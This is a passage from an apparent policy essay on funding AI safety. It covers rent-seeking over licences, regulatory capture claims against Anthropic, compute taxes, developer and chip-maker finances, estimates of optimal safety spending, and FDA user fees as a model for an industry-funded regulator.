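If n identical firms compete, they all spend the same amount, so X = n × x. Substituting this into the condition gives the spending of each firm and of all of them together:

x = R(n − 1) ÷ n²

X = R(n − 1) ÷ n

Suppose five developers compete for one licence that will bring the winner a total rent of 100 million dollars. Each spends 16 million on the contest, for a total of 80 million. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, which is worth 20 million, so each expects a net gain of only 4 million. Two developers would spend a total of 50 million, and ten would spend a total of 90 million.

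These totals depend on how much spending affects the decision. In Tullock's general version, each firm's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to a power, r. The formulas above assume r is 1. If r is 0.5, perhaps because officials rely mostly on published test results, the five developers spend 40 million in total. If r is 1.25, they spend the whole 100 million.

Lobbying is probably more valuable when officials negotiate privately than when they follow clear rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that informal talks ended both the June export-control restrictions on Anthropic's models and a limit the White House had reportedly pressed OpenAI to put on a release, within weeks. If officials awarded licences or cheap compute in the same way, every developer would have a strong reason to hire people who knew those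 officials.

Some of what firms spend competing for licences could be useful. If a government chose the developer with the best safety record, firms would have a reason to do safety research, although they would probably choose whatever research impressed the judges. In an auction, the winner's payment goes to the treasury instead of to lobbyists, but firms may still lobby over who can bid and how many licences are for sale.

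Taxing the rent also reduces how much developers spend competing for it. If the state takes 80 per cent, the licence is worth only 20 million dollars to the winner. Each of the five developers then spends 3.2 million, for a total of 16 million, and the state collects 80 million.

But developers then have a reason to fight over the tax rate. A cut from 80 to 50 per cent would shift 30 million dollars from the recipients of the safety money to the licence holder. If the two sides competed over that sum under Tullock's rule, each would spend 7.5 million. Adding the 16 million spent on winning the licence would bring the total to 31 million.

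The winner also has less to spend on its own safety research. After paying to compete for the licence, it keeps 16.8 million dollars at the 80 per cent rate, compared with 84 million if the state takes nothing. If the government expected developers to fund safety voluntarily, the tax would take most of the money they could have used.

### Why regulators may protect licence holders

Customers pay for the rent but usually don't lobby against it. George Stigler explained why in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). An industry has a few members with a great deal at stake, and they can offer politicians votes and money. Each customer loses too little to spend time studying the rules. Stigler concluded that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and shape it for their own benefit.

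The licensed developer's customers would have this problem if a regulator considered admitting one equally efficient rival. If each firm chose its output taking the other's as given, the price would fall from 8 dollars to about 6.33. The incumbent's yearly profit would drop from 250 million dollars to 111 million, so it could spend up to 139 million a year on keeping the rival out without being worse off than if the rival entered. The rival would gain only 111 million a year by entering. Customers would gain 97 million a year in total, but if there were 10 million of them, each would gain less than 10 dollars.

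Stigler also argued that an industry able to restrict entry would usually prefer that to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that share it. Likewise, if every qualified developer could get cheap compute, newcomers would compete away much of the benefit, so the established firms would want the government to limit the discount to a short list of developers.

A tax on the rent gives the state a similar interest. At a 32 per cent rate, the safety fund receives 80 million dollars a year from the single developer. Two developers earn a combined profit of 222 million dollars, of which the fund receives 71 million. With open competition there is no pure profit to tax, so the fund receives nothing. An official who believes in the fund's work could sincerely regard a new competitor as a threat to that work.

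Stigler's theory doesn't always predict what governments do. Congress ended federal control of airline routes and fares in 1978, although most large airlines opposed the change. AI developers also sell to banks, software companies and other large businesses that can afford lobbyists, so these customers may resist high prices better than airline passengers could.

### The charge that Anthropic wants protection from rivals

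David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of seeking this kind of protection. In October 2025 he called its approach a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). He claims that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, 2026). Sacks expects AI models to queue for approval as Americans queue for driving licences at the DMV.

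The argument started again on 30 November 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He outlined a law with five main elements:

- Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies, or testers they had licensed, would test the most advanced models and could cause a dangerous one to be blocked.
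- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.
- The government could stop a model's training or use if its capabilities passed set limits and the safeguards had not kept up.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that regulation aimed at laboratories with large legal teams would let the incumbents write the rules and shut everyone else out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

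Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) alleges that the regulation would rely on institutions tied to Anthropic by money and personal relationships. This would be a serious conflict of interest if those institutions did the testing. But shared donors and friendships don't establish who would be chosen to do it, and a law could bar testers with financial ties to any developer.

Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. Representative Greg Casar responded by repeating his call for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had agreed with Amodei's September essay that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

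Amodei had answered the charge of self-interest in August. Kahn reports that he said Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and helped smaller competitors. Many of the rules Anthropic supported exempted companies with low revenue or low training costs, or applied only to the most capable models.

In the November essay, Amodei also argues that states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). An incumbent looking for protection, by contrast, would normally want a single federal rule and a shield against lawsuits. Thezvi supports both of Amodei's positions but doubts that the proposed tests and audits would have much force.

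According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei also points out that caution led Anthropic to delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which he calls "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches replies in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors expected the rules to help the company.

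Amodei's motives matter less than the rules' effects. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut. A developer can likewise be right about the danger of AI and still profit from the rules it recommends. Whether a rule creates rents depends on whether it costs competitors more than it costs the leaders.

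The waiting period could hurt the leader most. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days and covers only models that advance the frontier, so a law with the same scope would give companies behind the leader time to catch up. The exemptions for small companies, however, offer less help to a company trying to overtake the leaders, because it loses them as it grows. A safety programme costing 50 million dollars a year would take 10 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of 500 million, but less than 0.1 per cent at Anthropic, whose revenue Kahn reports was running at 65 billion dollars a year.

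Kahn argues that regulation and competition can coexist, and notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. But anyone who meets those rules can open a restaurant, and a kitchen costs far less than a frontier model. The comparison supports open licences but not a cap.

Amodei's reply about smaller competitors doesn't cover his proposals on China. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. These controls would make compute scarcer for foreign rivals and probably leave more of it for American developers, including Anthropic, which is close to a compute-access rent. Amodei argues that a secure American lead would give companies room to work more carefully, but export controls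 wouldn't oblige them to do so.

A regulator with a duty to promote competition might be harder to capture. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that rules for a few frontier companies would not address concentration in the wider technology industry. They propose a new agency that would enforce safety tests and encourage competition. Such an agency would have a conflict of interest if its budget came from a rent that competition reduced.

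### Objections to taxing compute

A government could tax everyone's compute to avoid choosing favoured firms, but many economists dislike taxes on what businesses use to produce other things. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government that can tax consumption and pure profits should leave such inputs untaxed.

For example, a company might be able to do a job with either 100 dollars of compute or 110 dollars of labour. A 20 per cent compute tax raises the cost of using compute to 120 dollars, so the company switches to labour. The job now uses 10 dollars more of society's resources, and the government collects no compute tax on it. Irwin and colleagues' plan to tax only final consumers' tokens would avoid this problem.

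Robert Atkinson made a related argument in *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank. He argued that taxing machines that replace workers would slow productivity growth, and that governments should encourage companies to buy more of these machines. The same reasoning would count against taxing chips.

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), consider how a government could raise money if AI replaced most human work. They find that consumption taxes could provide much of the revenue at first. Later, autonomous AI systems might produce most of the economy's output and use a growing share of it themselves. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing those systems to harvesting a renewable resource, such as fish, where taking more now leaves less to grow. A dollar reinvested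 at 20 per cent a year grows to about 2.50 dollars in five years, so an early tax can leave a government less to tax later. The best tax rate depends on how much people value the future.

A compute tax is even more wasteful when the government has first restricted licences, because the restriction gives developers market power. The earlier tax of 2 dollars per chip-hour on the licensed developer destroyed 69 cents of value for each dollar raised. In a competitive market with the same customers and costs, the tax would raise 160 million dollars and destroy 20 million dollars of value, or 12.5 cents for each dollar raised.

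Supporters of a compute tax can reply that these calculations leave out the danger to other people. Suppose the job that uses 100 dollars of compute also causes 20 dollars of expected harm to others. Its full cost is then 120 dollars, and the tax saves society 10 dollars by making the company switch to labour that costs 110 dollars.

Atkinson was writing about jobs and productivity, and Korinek and Lockwood about replacing lost tax revenue. Jones was asking about the danger that laboratories impose on others, which is a separate issue from whether a compute tax is a good source of revenue. But this distinction supports only a tax that matches the harm, and it doesn't show that the revenue should go to safety research.

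### Paying for safety without a rent

A government can pay for safety work from general taxation instead of creating a rent, as Britain does for its AI Security Institute. The US federal government spends about 7 trillion dollars a year, so a safety programme of 100 million would take one dollar in every 70,000. Ordinary taxes discourage some work and investment, and American budget guidance from 1992 put that loss at 25 cents for each dollar raised. At that rate, raising 80 million dollars would cause a loss of about 20 million, compared with 125 million from restricting licences in the earlier example.

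The weakness of general taxation is political, because safety research has to compete with hospitals and defence in every budget, and a new government can cut it before a long project has produced results. Taxpayers also pay to reduce a risk that a few companies create and profit from. A legislature that isn't worried about AI may provide nothing, although it might not pass a licensing law or a levy either.

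Tax credits would let companies subtract part of their safety spending from their tax bills. If a developer already spends 100 million dollars on safety and a 20 per cent credit persuades it to spend 110 million, the government gives up 22 million to get 10 million of extra research. A credit that covered only spending above the previous year's level would cost 2 million if it had the same effect, but a company could cut its safety budget one year to claim more the next.

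Tax officials would also have to decide what counts as safety research, and companies would have a reason to relabel capability research. A developer without taxable profits would get nothing unless the government paid the credit in cash. And because the company would still choose the research, the credit wouldn't pay for independent testers or a regulator.

Philanthropists can act faster than legislatures and can fund researchers who criticise both companies and governments. But their support can disappear suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, which backed AI safety among other causes, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it, and some researchers never received the grants it had promised. A charity also can't force a developer to give testers access or stop a dangerous model.

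Philanthropy is not always independent of the industry's profits either. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that he and Anthropic's other co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If some of that money went to safety research, the research would still depend partly on the success of an AI company, and the donors would choose who received it.

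Each alternative has to do better than a rent-funded scheme would in practice. There is still disagreement about whether the rent would be large enough to pay for the safety work, and whether firms that pay for a regulator come to control it. Critics also doubt that earmarked money would reach safety research, and that governments would choose well which developers and researchers to support.

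## How large the rents are, who holds them and what safety work costs

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made an operating profit of 77.5 billion dollars in the three months to 25 October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent data centres full of AI chips, both made operating losses in the three months to September. A tax on operating profits would have raised a great deal from Nvidia and nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic.

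Operating profit is what remains of revenue after the costs of running the business, before interest and tax. It includes the competitive return as well as any rent. No American developer holds a licence that keeps rivals out, so none of these profits is a licensing rent:

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating profit | Margin | Kind of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, quarter to 25 October 2026 | $115.8bn | $77.5bn | 67% | Company results |
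| Amazon's cloud business, 2025 | $128.7bn | $45.6bn | 35% | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn | −3% | Prospectus, unaudited |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1bn | −$20.9bn | −160% | Leaked audited accounts |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10bn | −$10.9bn | −109% | Press reports of an investor presentation |

### Chip makers and cloud providers

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 per cent, so it kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after paying to produce what it sold. If its investors would accept an operating margin of 25 per cent, Nvidia would have needed an operating profit of 29 billion dollars for the quarter, and the other 48.5 billion would be rent. The 25 per cent is a guess, and part of the remainder is a return on years of design work that could have failed. But even if investors required 40 per cent, the rent would be 31 billion dollars,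 more than OpenAI and Anthropic together took in sales in a quarter.

Scarcity explains some of this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of GPUs rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Anyone who already owned chips gained from the higher price without supplying anything more.

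Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 per cent in the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*. On forecast sales of 130 billion dollars, that would still leave a gross profit of about 93 billion, up from 87 billion in the latest quarter.

Amazon's cloud business is also very profitable, although much of what it sells is ordinary computing and storage. Investment in data centres and equipment now takes most of the largest cloud firms' operating profit, as Epoch AI points out, so they have less cash to spare than their profits suggest. Accounting rules spread the cost of that investment over several years. A firm that spends 60 billion dollars on chips it expects to last five years records a cost of only 12 billion in the first year. If the chips lose their value after three years, the firm will have overstated its early profits.

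Much of AI developers' money goes to the firms that sell them compute. OpenAI paid Microsoft roughly 17.2 billion dollars in 2025, about 4 billion more than OpenAI's revenue, according to Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses*. Amazon and Google sell compute to Anthropic and own part of it. Each stake is worth more than 100 billion dollars, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, which draws on a CNBC report.

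A rival developer can also collect scarcity profits. xAI agreed to rent one data centre and part of another to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, and Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

The best figures for OpenAI come from its audited accounts for 2025, which Zitron (2026) first reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. He says the Financial Times verified them independently. Jacobs gives the breakdown in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. OpenAI's cost of revenue, which includes running its models for customers, was 7.5 billion dollars, leaving 5.6 billion from its sales. It spent more than three times that remainder, 19.2 billion, on research and development.

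The figures for 2026 are less certain. OpenAI's revenue rose to 10 billion dollars in the third quarter and its operating loss grew from 10.1 to 10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The article relies on press reports about an investor presentation, one of them based on an unnamed source.

Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus the company filed on 2 November. Revenue rose from 11.6 billion dollars in the second quarter to 17 billion in the third, but an operating profit of 974 million became a loss of 567 million. In the prospectus, Anthropic attributes the loss primarily to 5 billion dollars of compute under short-term contracts and 2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

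Short-term compute costs Anthropic "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. If it cost twice as much, 2.5 billion of the 5 billion dollars Anthropic spent on it in the quarter was a premium for getting chips quickly. Without that premium, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about 1.9 billion dollars. In that case, the sellers of compute received a scarcity profit that would otherwise have gone to Anthropic.

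Anthropic's operations brought in 6.6 billion dollars more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, a company that researches private firms. A company can have positive cash flow and still report an operating loss because some costs, such as the donation charges, don't require a cash payment in the same period. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi calls Anthropic profitable and notes that it still has 131 billion of the 141 billion dollars it has raised.

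Anthropic will need that money to meet its contracts. They total about 895 billion dollars, almost all for compute and infrastructure, and 69.8 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The 69.8 billion is slightly more than a year of sales at the third-quarter rate.

Despite its small operating loss, Anthropic earns a large margin on the models it has already built. It spent 8.9 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Gan takes from the filing that at most 27 per cent of this was for paying customers. If so, serving them required no more than 2.4 billion dollars of compute, and they paid Anthropic 16.3 billion.

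Most of that margin is probably a quasi-rent on research and training that Anthropic has already paid for. If a government took it, the company would have less money to train its next model. The company also has to recover its operating losses from 2023 to September 2026, which total 12.9 billion dollars.

### The rents investors expect

Anthropic sold its first public shares at 83 dollars each on 18 November, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, which cites an unnamed person familiar with the sale. That price values the company at more than 1.4 trillion dollars. Investors had previously put in 141 billion, and the sale could add another 68.5 billion. Subtracting both amounts from the valuation leaves about 1.2 trillion, which is roughly what investors think Anthropic's future profits above a competitive return are worth today.

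At a discount rate of 10 per cent, Anthropic would have to earn 120 billion dollars a year above the competitive return, for ever, to justify that difference. Some of this would reward early investors for risking everything they invested. The estimate can also change quickly. Some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about 2 trillion to 1.5 trillion dollars within a week in October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

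Developers may also spend much of the expected rent before they earn it. In Tullock's lottery, five identical firms together spend 80 per cent of the prize trying to win it. If the AI race works similarly, developers spend their future rents on chips and data centres today, and the suppliers collect much of the money.

A cap on licences could change this division. With fewer firms bidding for chips, compute would get cheaper and licensed developers would keep more of what customers pay. Their rent would then come partly from Nvidia and the cloud firms. This gain would be smaller if firms without licences could use the chips for something else.

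### What this means for a charge on developers

A tax on pure profit would currently raise nothing from OpenAI, but a levy on revenue would raise money from both OpenAI and Anthropic. A 1 per cent levy would have cost Anthropic about 170 million dollars for the third quarter and OpenAI about 100 million. It would have increased Anthropic's operating loss by 30 per cent and OpenAI's by less than 1 per cent.

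Both companies could afford this, but only by drawing on investors' capital or charging customers more. Supporters could still defend the levy as payment for the risk that developers impose on others, but less easily as a way of sharing an existing rent.

The same levy on Nvidia would have raised 1.16 billion dollars in a quarter, more than four times as much as from the two developers, and Nvidia could easily have paid it out of profit. The American government has already claimed a share of some chip sales to China. But Nvidia's sales are a poor measure of who builds dangerous models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Including the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta, the share was probably still below half.

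Nvidia's profits do not depend on any safety licence, so taxing them avoids the main objection to creating new rents. The government would still have to justify charging chip makers, and to some extent all their customers, for a danger that arises mainly in a few laboratories.

### What public institutes and safety research cost

Public testing bodies have small budgets compared with those of the companies they test. The UK AI Security Institute said in 2025 that its funding was £66 million a year, or between $85 million and $90 million. The European Commission planned to spend €46.5 million setting up its AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models and also promotes the use of AI. Congress allowed up to $10 million in the 2024 budget for the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

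These amounts total roughly $150 million, about what OpenAI lost every 30 hours in the third quarter. They come from different years and fund different work, and the European figure is an initial sum.

Worldwide spending on safety research is harder to count because companies don't report it in a comparable way. Stephen McAleese estimated in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) that Open Philanthropy, then probably the largest donor, was giving about 46 million dollars a year. All philanthropic funding was probably around 100 million dollars a year then and has probably grown since.

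Companies may now spend much more than this. If safety research took 4.4 per cent of Anthropic's total compute, a rough estimate from its figures for one week in July, that compute would have cost about 390 million dollars in the first half of 2026, before salaries. The true amount could be much lower, because the estimate treats all compute not used to serve paying customers as research. Still, a single developer could plausibly be spending more on safety compute than the three public bodies spend on everything.

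### How much spending Jones's model justifies

Jones asked how much it would be worth spending on AI safety. American agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, which is more than GDP (yearly economic output) per person, at 85,000 dollars.

The amount worth spending also depends on whether money reduces the risk. In the basic case, the danger is a 1 per cent chance of human extinction, which either happens or doesn't after ten years. No amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending equal to a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and each further dollar does less than the one before. Jones shows that any spending at all is worthwhile only if, approximately:

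ξ × T × W > 1

ξ (xi) is the share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate, here 0.5. T is the number of years before the danger arrives, here 10. W is the value of the lives that would be lost to the removable risk, measured in years of GDP.

To find W, Jones values the life a person would have left ten years from now at about 120 times annual GDP per person. A 1 per cent risk therefore means an expected loss of 1.2 years of GDP per person, and since half the risk can be removed, W is 0.6. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1 per cent, the product would be 0.3, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

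In the basic case, the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If only a fifth of the risk can be removed, the best amount falls to 5.9 per cent of GDP. Both figures exclude the value of future generations. Including one future generation the size of today's population raises the basic figure from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

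Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all, and the value of a life ranged from 5 to 15 million dollars. The best level of spending was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent of the simulations, zero in 33.1 per cent, and somewhere in between in fewer than 2 per cent.

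Jones chose the ranges, so the 65.1 per cent isn't the probability that a government should spend that much. Somebody who believes the risk is tiny, or that nobody knows how to reduce it, can accept the model and still conclude that the government should spend nothing. The most important unknown is how much another dollar would reduce the risk, and there is almost no evidence about this.

### What a levy would raise

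Suppose a levy covers developers with a combined 135 billion dollars of yearly revenue. This is close to the combined annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's was 81 billion dollars at the end of October, according to The Business Times. OpenAI reported an annualised figure of about 50 billion that month (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

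A levy of 0.02 per cent on 135 billion dollars raises 27 million, and one of 0.03 per cent raises 40.5 million. At 1 per cent, it raises 1.35 billion. The amounts are much smaller if the law uses revenue that the companies have already recorded:

| Revenue used for the levy | 0.02% | 0.03% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $135bn, the illustrative figure | $27m | $40.5m | $1.35bn |
| $108bn, four times third-quarter 2026 sales | $21.6m | $32.3m | $1.08bn |
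| $17.7bn, actual sales in 2025 | $3.5m | $5.3m | $177m |

The two lowest rates on $135 billion would cover the $10 million that Congress allowed for the American centre and New York's $10.4 million for its oversight law, but not a body like the UK institute, which would need a rate of about 0.065 per cent. A rate of about 0.11 per cent would cover all three public bodies, and a 1 per cent levy would cover them almost nine times over.

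No plausible levy on developers would raise close to Jones's figure of 1 per cent of American GDP, or about 300 billion dollars a year. That is more than twice the illustrative revenue, so a 1 per cent levy on that revenue would raise less than half a per cent of Jones's figure. Only Nvidia earns profits on this scale, with operating profit of 310 billion dollars a year at its latest quarterly rate.

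But not all of the spending Jones calculates would have to go through a safety fund. He compares it with the economic activity Americans gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic, worth 4 per cent of GDP. By the same reasoning, the total would include the cost of delaying a dangerous model or moving compute away from capability research. His calculation is therefore a better argument for expensive precautions in general than for a research budget of 300 billion dollars.

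### Paying for a permanent institution from unstable income

A testing institute has to pay its staff every year, but AI companies' revenue can change enormously from one quarter to the next. According to Landymore, OpenAI reported a figure of about 50 billion dollars in October, 20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month earlier. A 1 per cent levy would have raised 200 million dollars less on the lower figure. A law would need to define revenue precisely and use audited figures, even though these are out of date in a fast-growing industry.

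A charge on profit would be less stable still. Suppose a company has sales of 100 million dollars and costs of 80 million. If its prices fall by 10 per cent and it sells the same amount, its revenue also falls by 10 per cent, but its profit falls by half, from 20 million to 10 million. An institute that depended on a share of that profit would lose half its income. This could easily happen in AI if competitors or free models forced prices down, perhaps just as cheaper models were reaching more users and giving the institute more to test.

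Rapid growth in funding followed by a standstill can also cause trouble. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, and universities hired more researchers and built new laboratories. When the budget stopped growing, a much smaller share of grant applications succeeded. A safety fund that grew with AI revenue could likewise leave young researchers competing for scarce grants if that revenue crashed.

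The fund could avoid this by saving. In the earlier example, an auction of four licences raised nearly 2.5 billion dollars. If the government invested that sum, it could spend 4 per cent of it a year, or almost 100 million dollars, long after the licences had expired. That would be enough for an institute the size of Britain's. A yearly levy could build up a similar reserve more slowly, although a legislature might be tempted to spend that reserve on something else.

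### Whether staff and ideas are scarcer than money

A larger budget also helps only if the field can spend it well. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, some 600 of them on technical research. A levy that raised 1.35 billion dollars would provide 1.2 million dollars for each of the 1,100. Jones's 1 per cent of GDP would provide more than 270 million each, which they couldn't spend well. His model leaves out this problem because it assumes that the first dollars do the most good however quickly the money arrives.

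New money can also end up in higher salaries. Suppose 1,000 researchers earn 300,000 dollars each, and a fund adds 150 million dollars to the 300 million their employers already spend. If only 100 more qualified people are available in the first year, average pay could rise to 409,000 dollars, a 36 per cent increase for 10 per cent more researchers. Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that a significant part of the increase in American government research spending went into higher pay.

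A public institute competes for staff with companies such as Meta, which has offered top researchers what Epoch AI calls "enormous compensation packages". Using the fund to raise salaries can still be useful if it brings people from capability research into testing, even though the number of AI researchers stays the same, but it achieves very little if it only moves people from one safety group to another.

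Training people takes longer than a budget cycle, so a fund could start with scholarships, shared software and compute, and hire more senior staff as they became available. Some safety work needs large amounts of compute more than large teams, and this may become more common as AI systems do more of the research. The amended prospectus that Rijo quotes warns that Anthropic may "imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If AI systems could also run safety experiments, money could buy more research without a proportional increase in staff, but people would still have to choose the questions and check the results.

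The return on a levy depends on whether a shortage of money, people or ideas limits the field today, although Jones's model doesn't depend on this. A few tens of millions of dollars could pay for specific tasks, such as testing models before release. A fund of over a billion dollars a year would need many more researchers and projects than the field had in 2025, so a government could sensibly begin at a lower rate and raise it as institutions showed they could use the money.

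## Whether regulators paid by the firms they license stay independent

A levy of a few hundredths of a per cent could pay for an office to test frontier models, but the money would come from the developers whose models it tests. A common objection is that whoever pays a regulator controls it. This is a danger if the firms can cut the regulator's income when they dislike its decisions. If a legislature sets the charge and the firms must pay it whatever the regulator decides, paying gives them no more control than taxpayers have over the tax office.

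American regulators of drugs, nuclear power and securities have taken much of their money from industry for decades. Britain and the European Union have recently begun charging large online platforms too.

### How drug companies pay the FDA

Until 1992, Congress paid for drug reviews out of taxes, and companies and patients complained that the reviews took too long. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) then let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and in return the agency promised to finish most reviews by set deadlines. In the 2025 financial year, a company paid $4.3 million for an application with clinical data and just over $400,000 in annual programme fees, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. User fees supply about half of the FDA's budget and roughly two-thirds of what it spends on regulating human drugs.

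A company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. A formula in the law also limits the total the agency can raise, so approving one more drug doesn't give it a bigger budget.

The industry has more influence over the terms of the law, which Congress must renew every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets the agency's review times and other goals, and the FDA sends it to Congress. Orelli (2026) reports in *BIO 2026* that the latest round took 127 sessions. In January, nine FDA officials met seven industry representatives to discuss the agency's finances (FDA, 2026). Four of the seven came from Eli Lilly, Bayer, Vertex and Alkermes.

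These talks also cover how the FDA can spend the fees. RAPS's *PDUFA VIII FDA, industry make significant progress toward agreement* reports that in March the FDA agreed with the industry that it should use one reserve only to hire and keep drug reviewers. The original law allowed the FDA to use the companies' fees to review new drugs faster, but not to monitor drugs already on sale for side effects. Congress didn't relax this restriction until 2002, ten years later.

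The public has a smaller part. The FDA held an open meeting in July 2025, before the negotiations, and it consults patient groups as well as companies. Most of the bargaining was over by the time the public could comment on the proposed letter. The FDA published it on 14 August 2026 and took comments until 16 October, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

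If Congress doesn't renew the law by 30 September 2027, the FDA will lose its authority to collect these fees. Reviews would then slow down, so companies have little reason to want the law to expire. The deadline may give politicians more leverage than it gives companies. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) predicts that the White House or Congress will use the bill as a bargaining chip. The previous renewal became law in September 2022, on the day the old law expired.

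Congress also kept some control by letting the FDA collect fees only if Congress provides a minimum amount of tax money, a rule that American Action Forum's *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement* calls a "trigger". The rule stops Congress from replacing the FDA's whole budget with fees, but it also ties the fees to yearly spending bills. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, the FDA couldn't accept new drug applications that required a fee.

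### Faster reviews and later safety problems

The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that earlier access to drugs under the law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs the FDA approved and later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years.

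In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn examined whether the deadlines led the FDA to approve some drugs too hastily. The agency aims to decide on 90 per cent of applications in time, so a reviewer who has nearly finished with an application has a strong reason to approve it before the deadline and much less reason to hurry afterwards. The researchers compared new drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. About 14 per cent of the first group later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a new "black box" warning (the most serious kind on an American drug label), compared with 3 per cent of the others.

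The FDA found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted missing "four or five of the black box warnings" but said the FDA's records had errors too. After corrections, the rates were 15 per cent for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent for the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is about 13 drugs and 11 drugs respectively. The risk was still three times as high for drugs approved near a deadline, but with so few cases, a handful of disputed warnings could change the result considerably.

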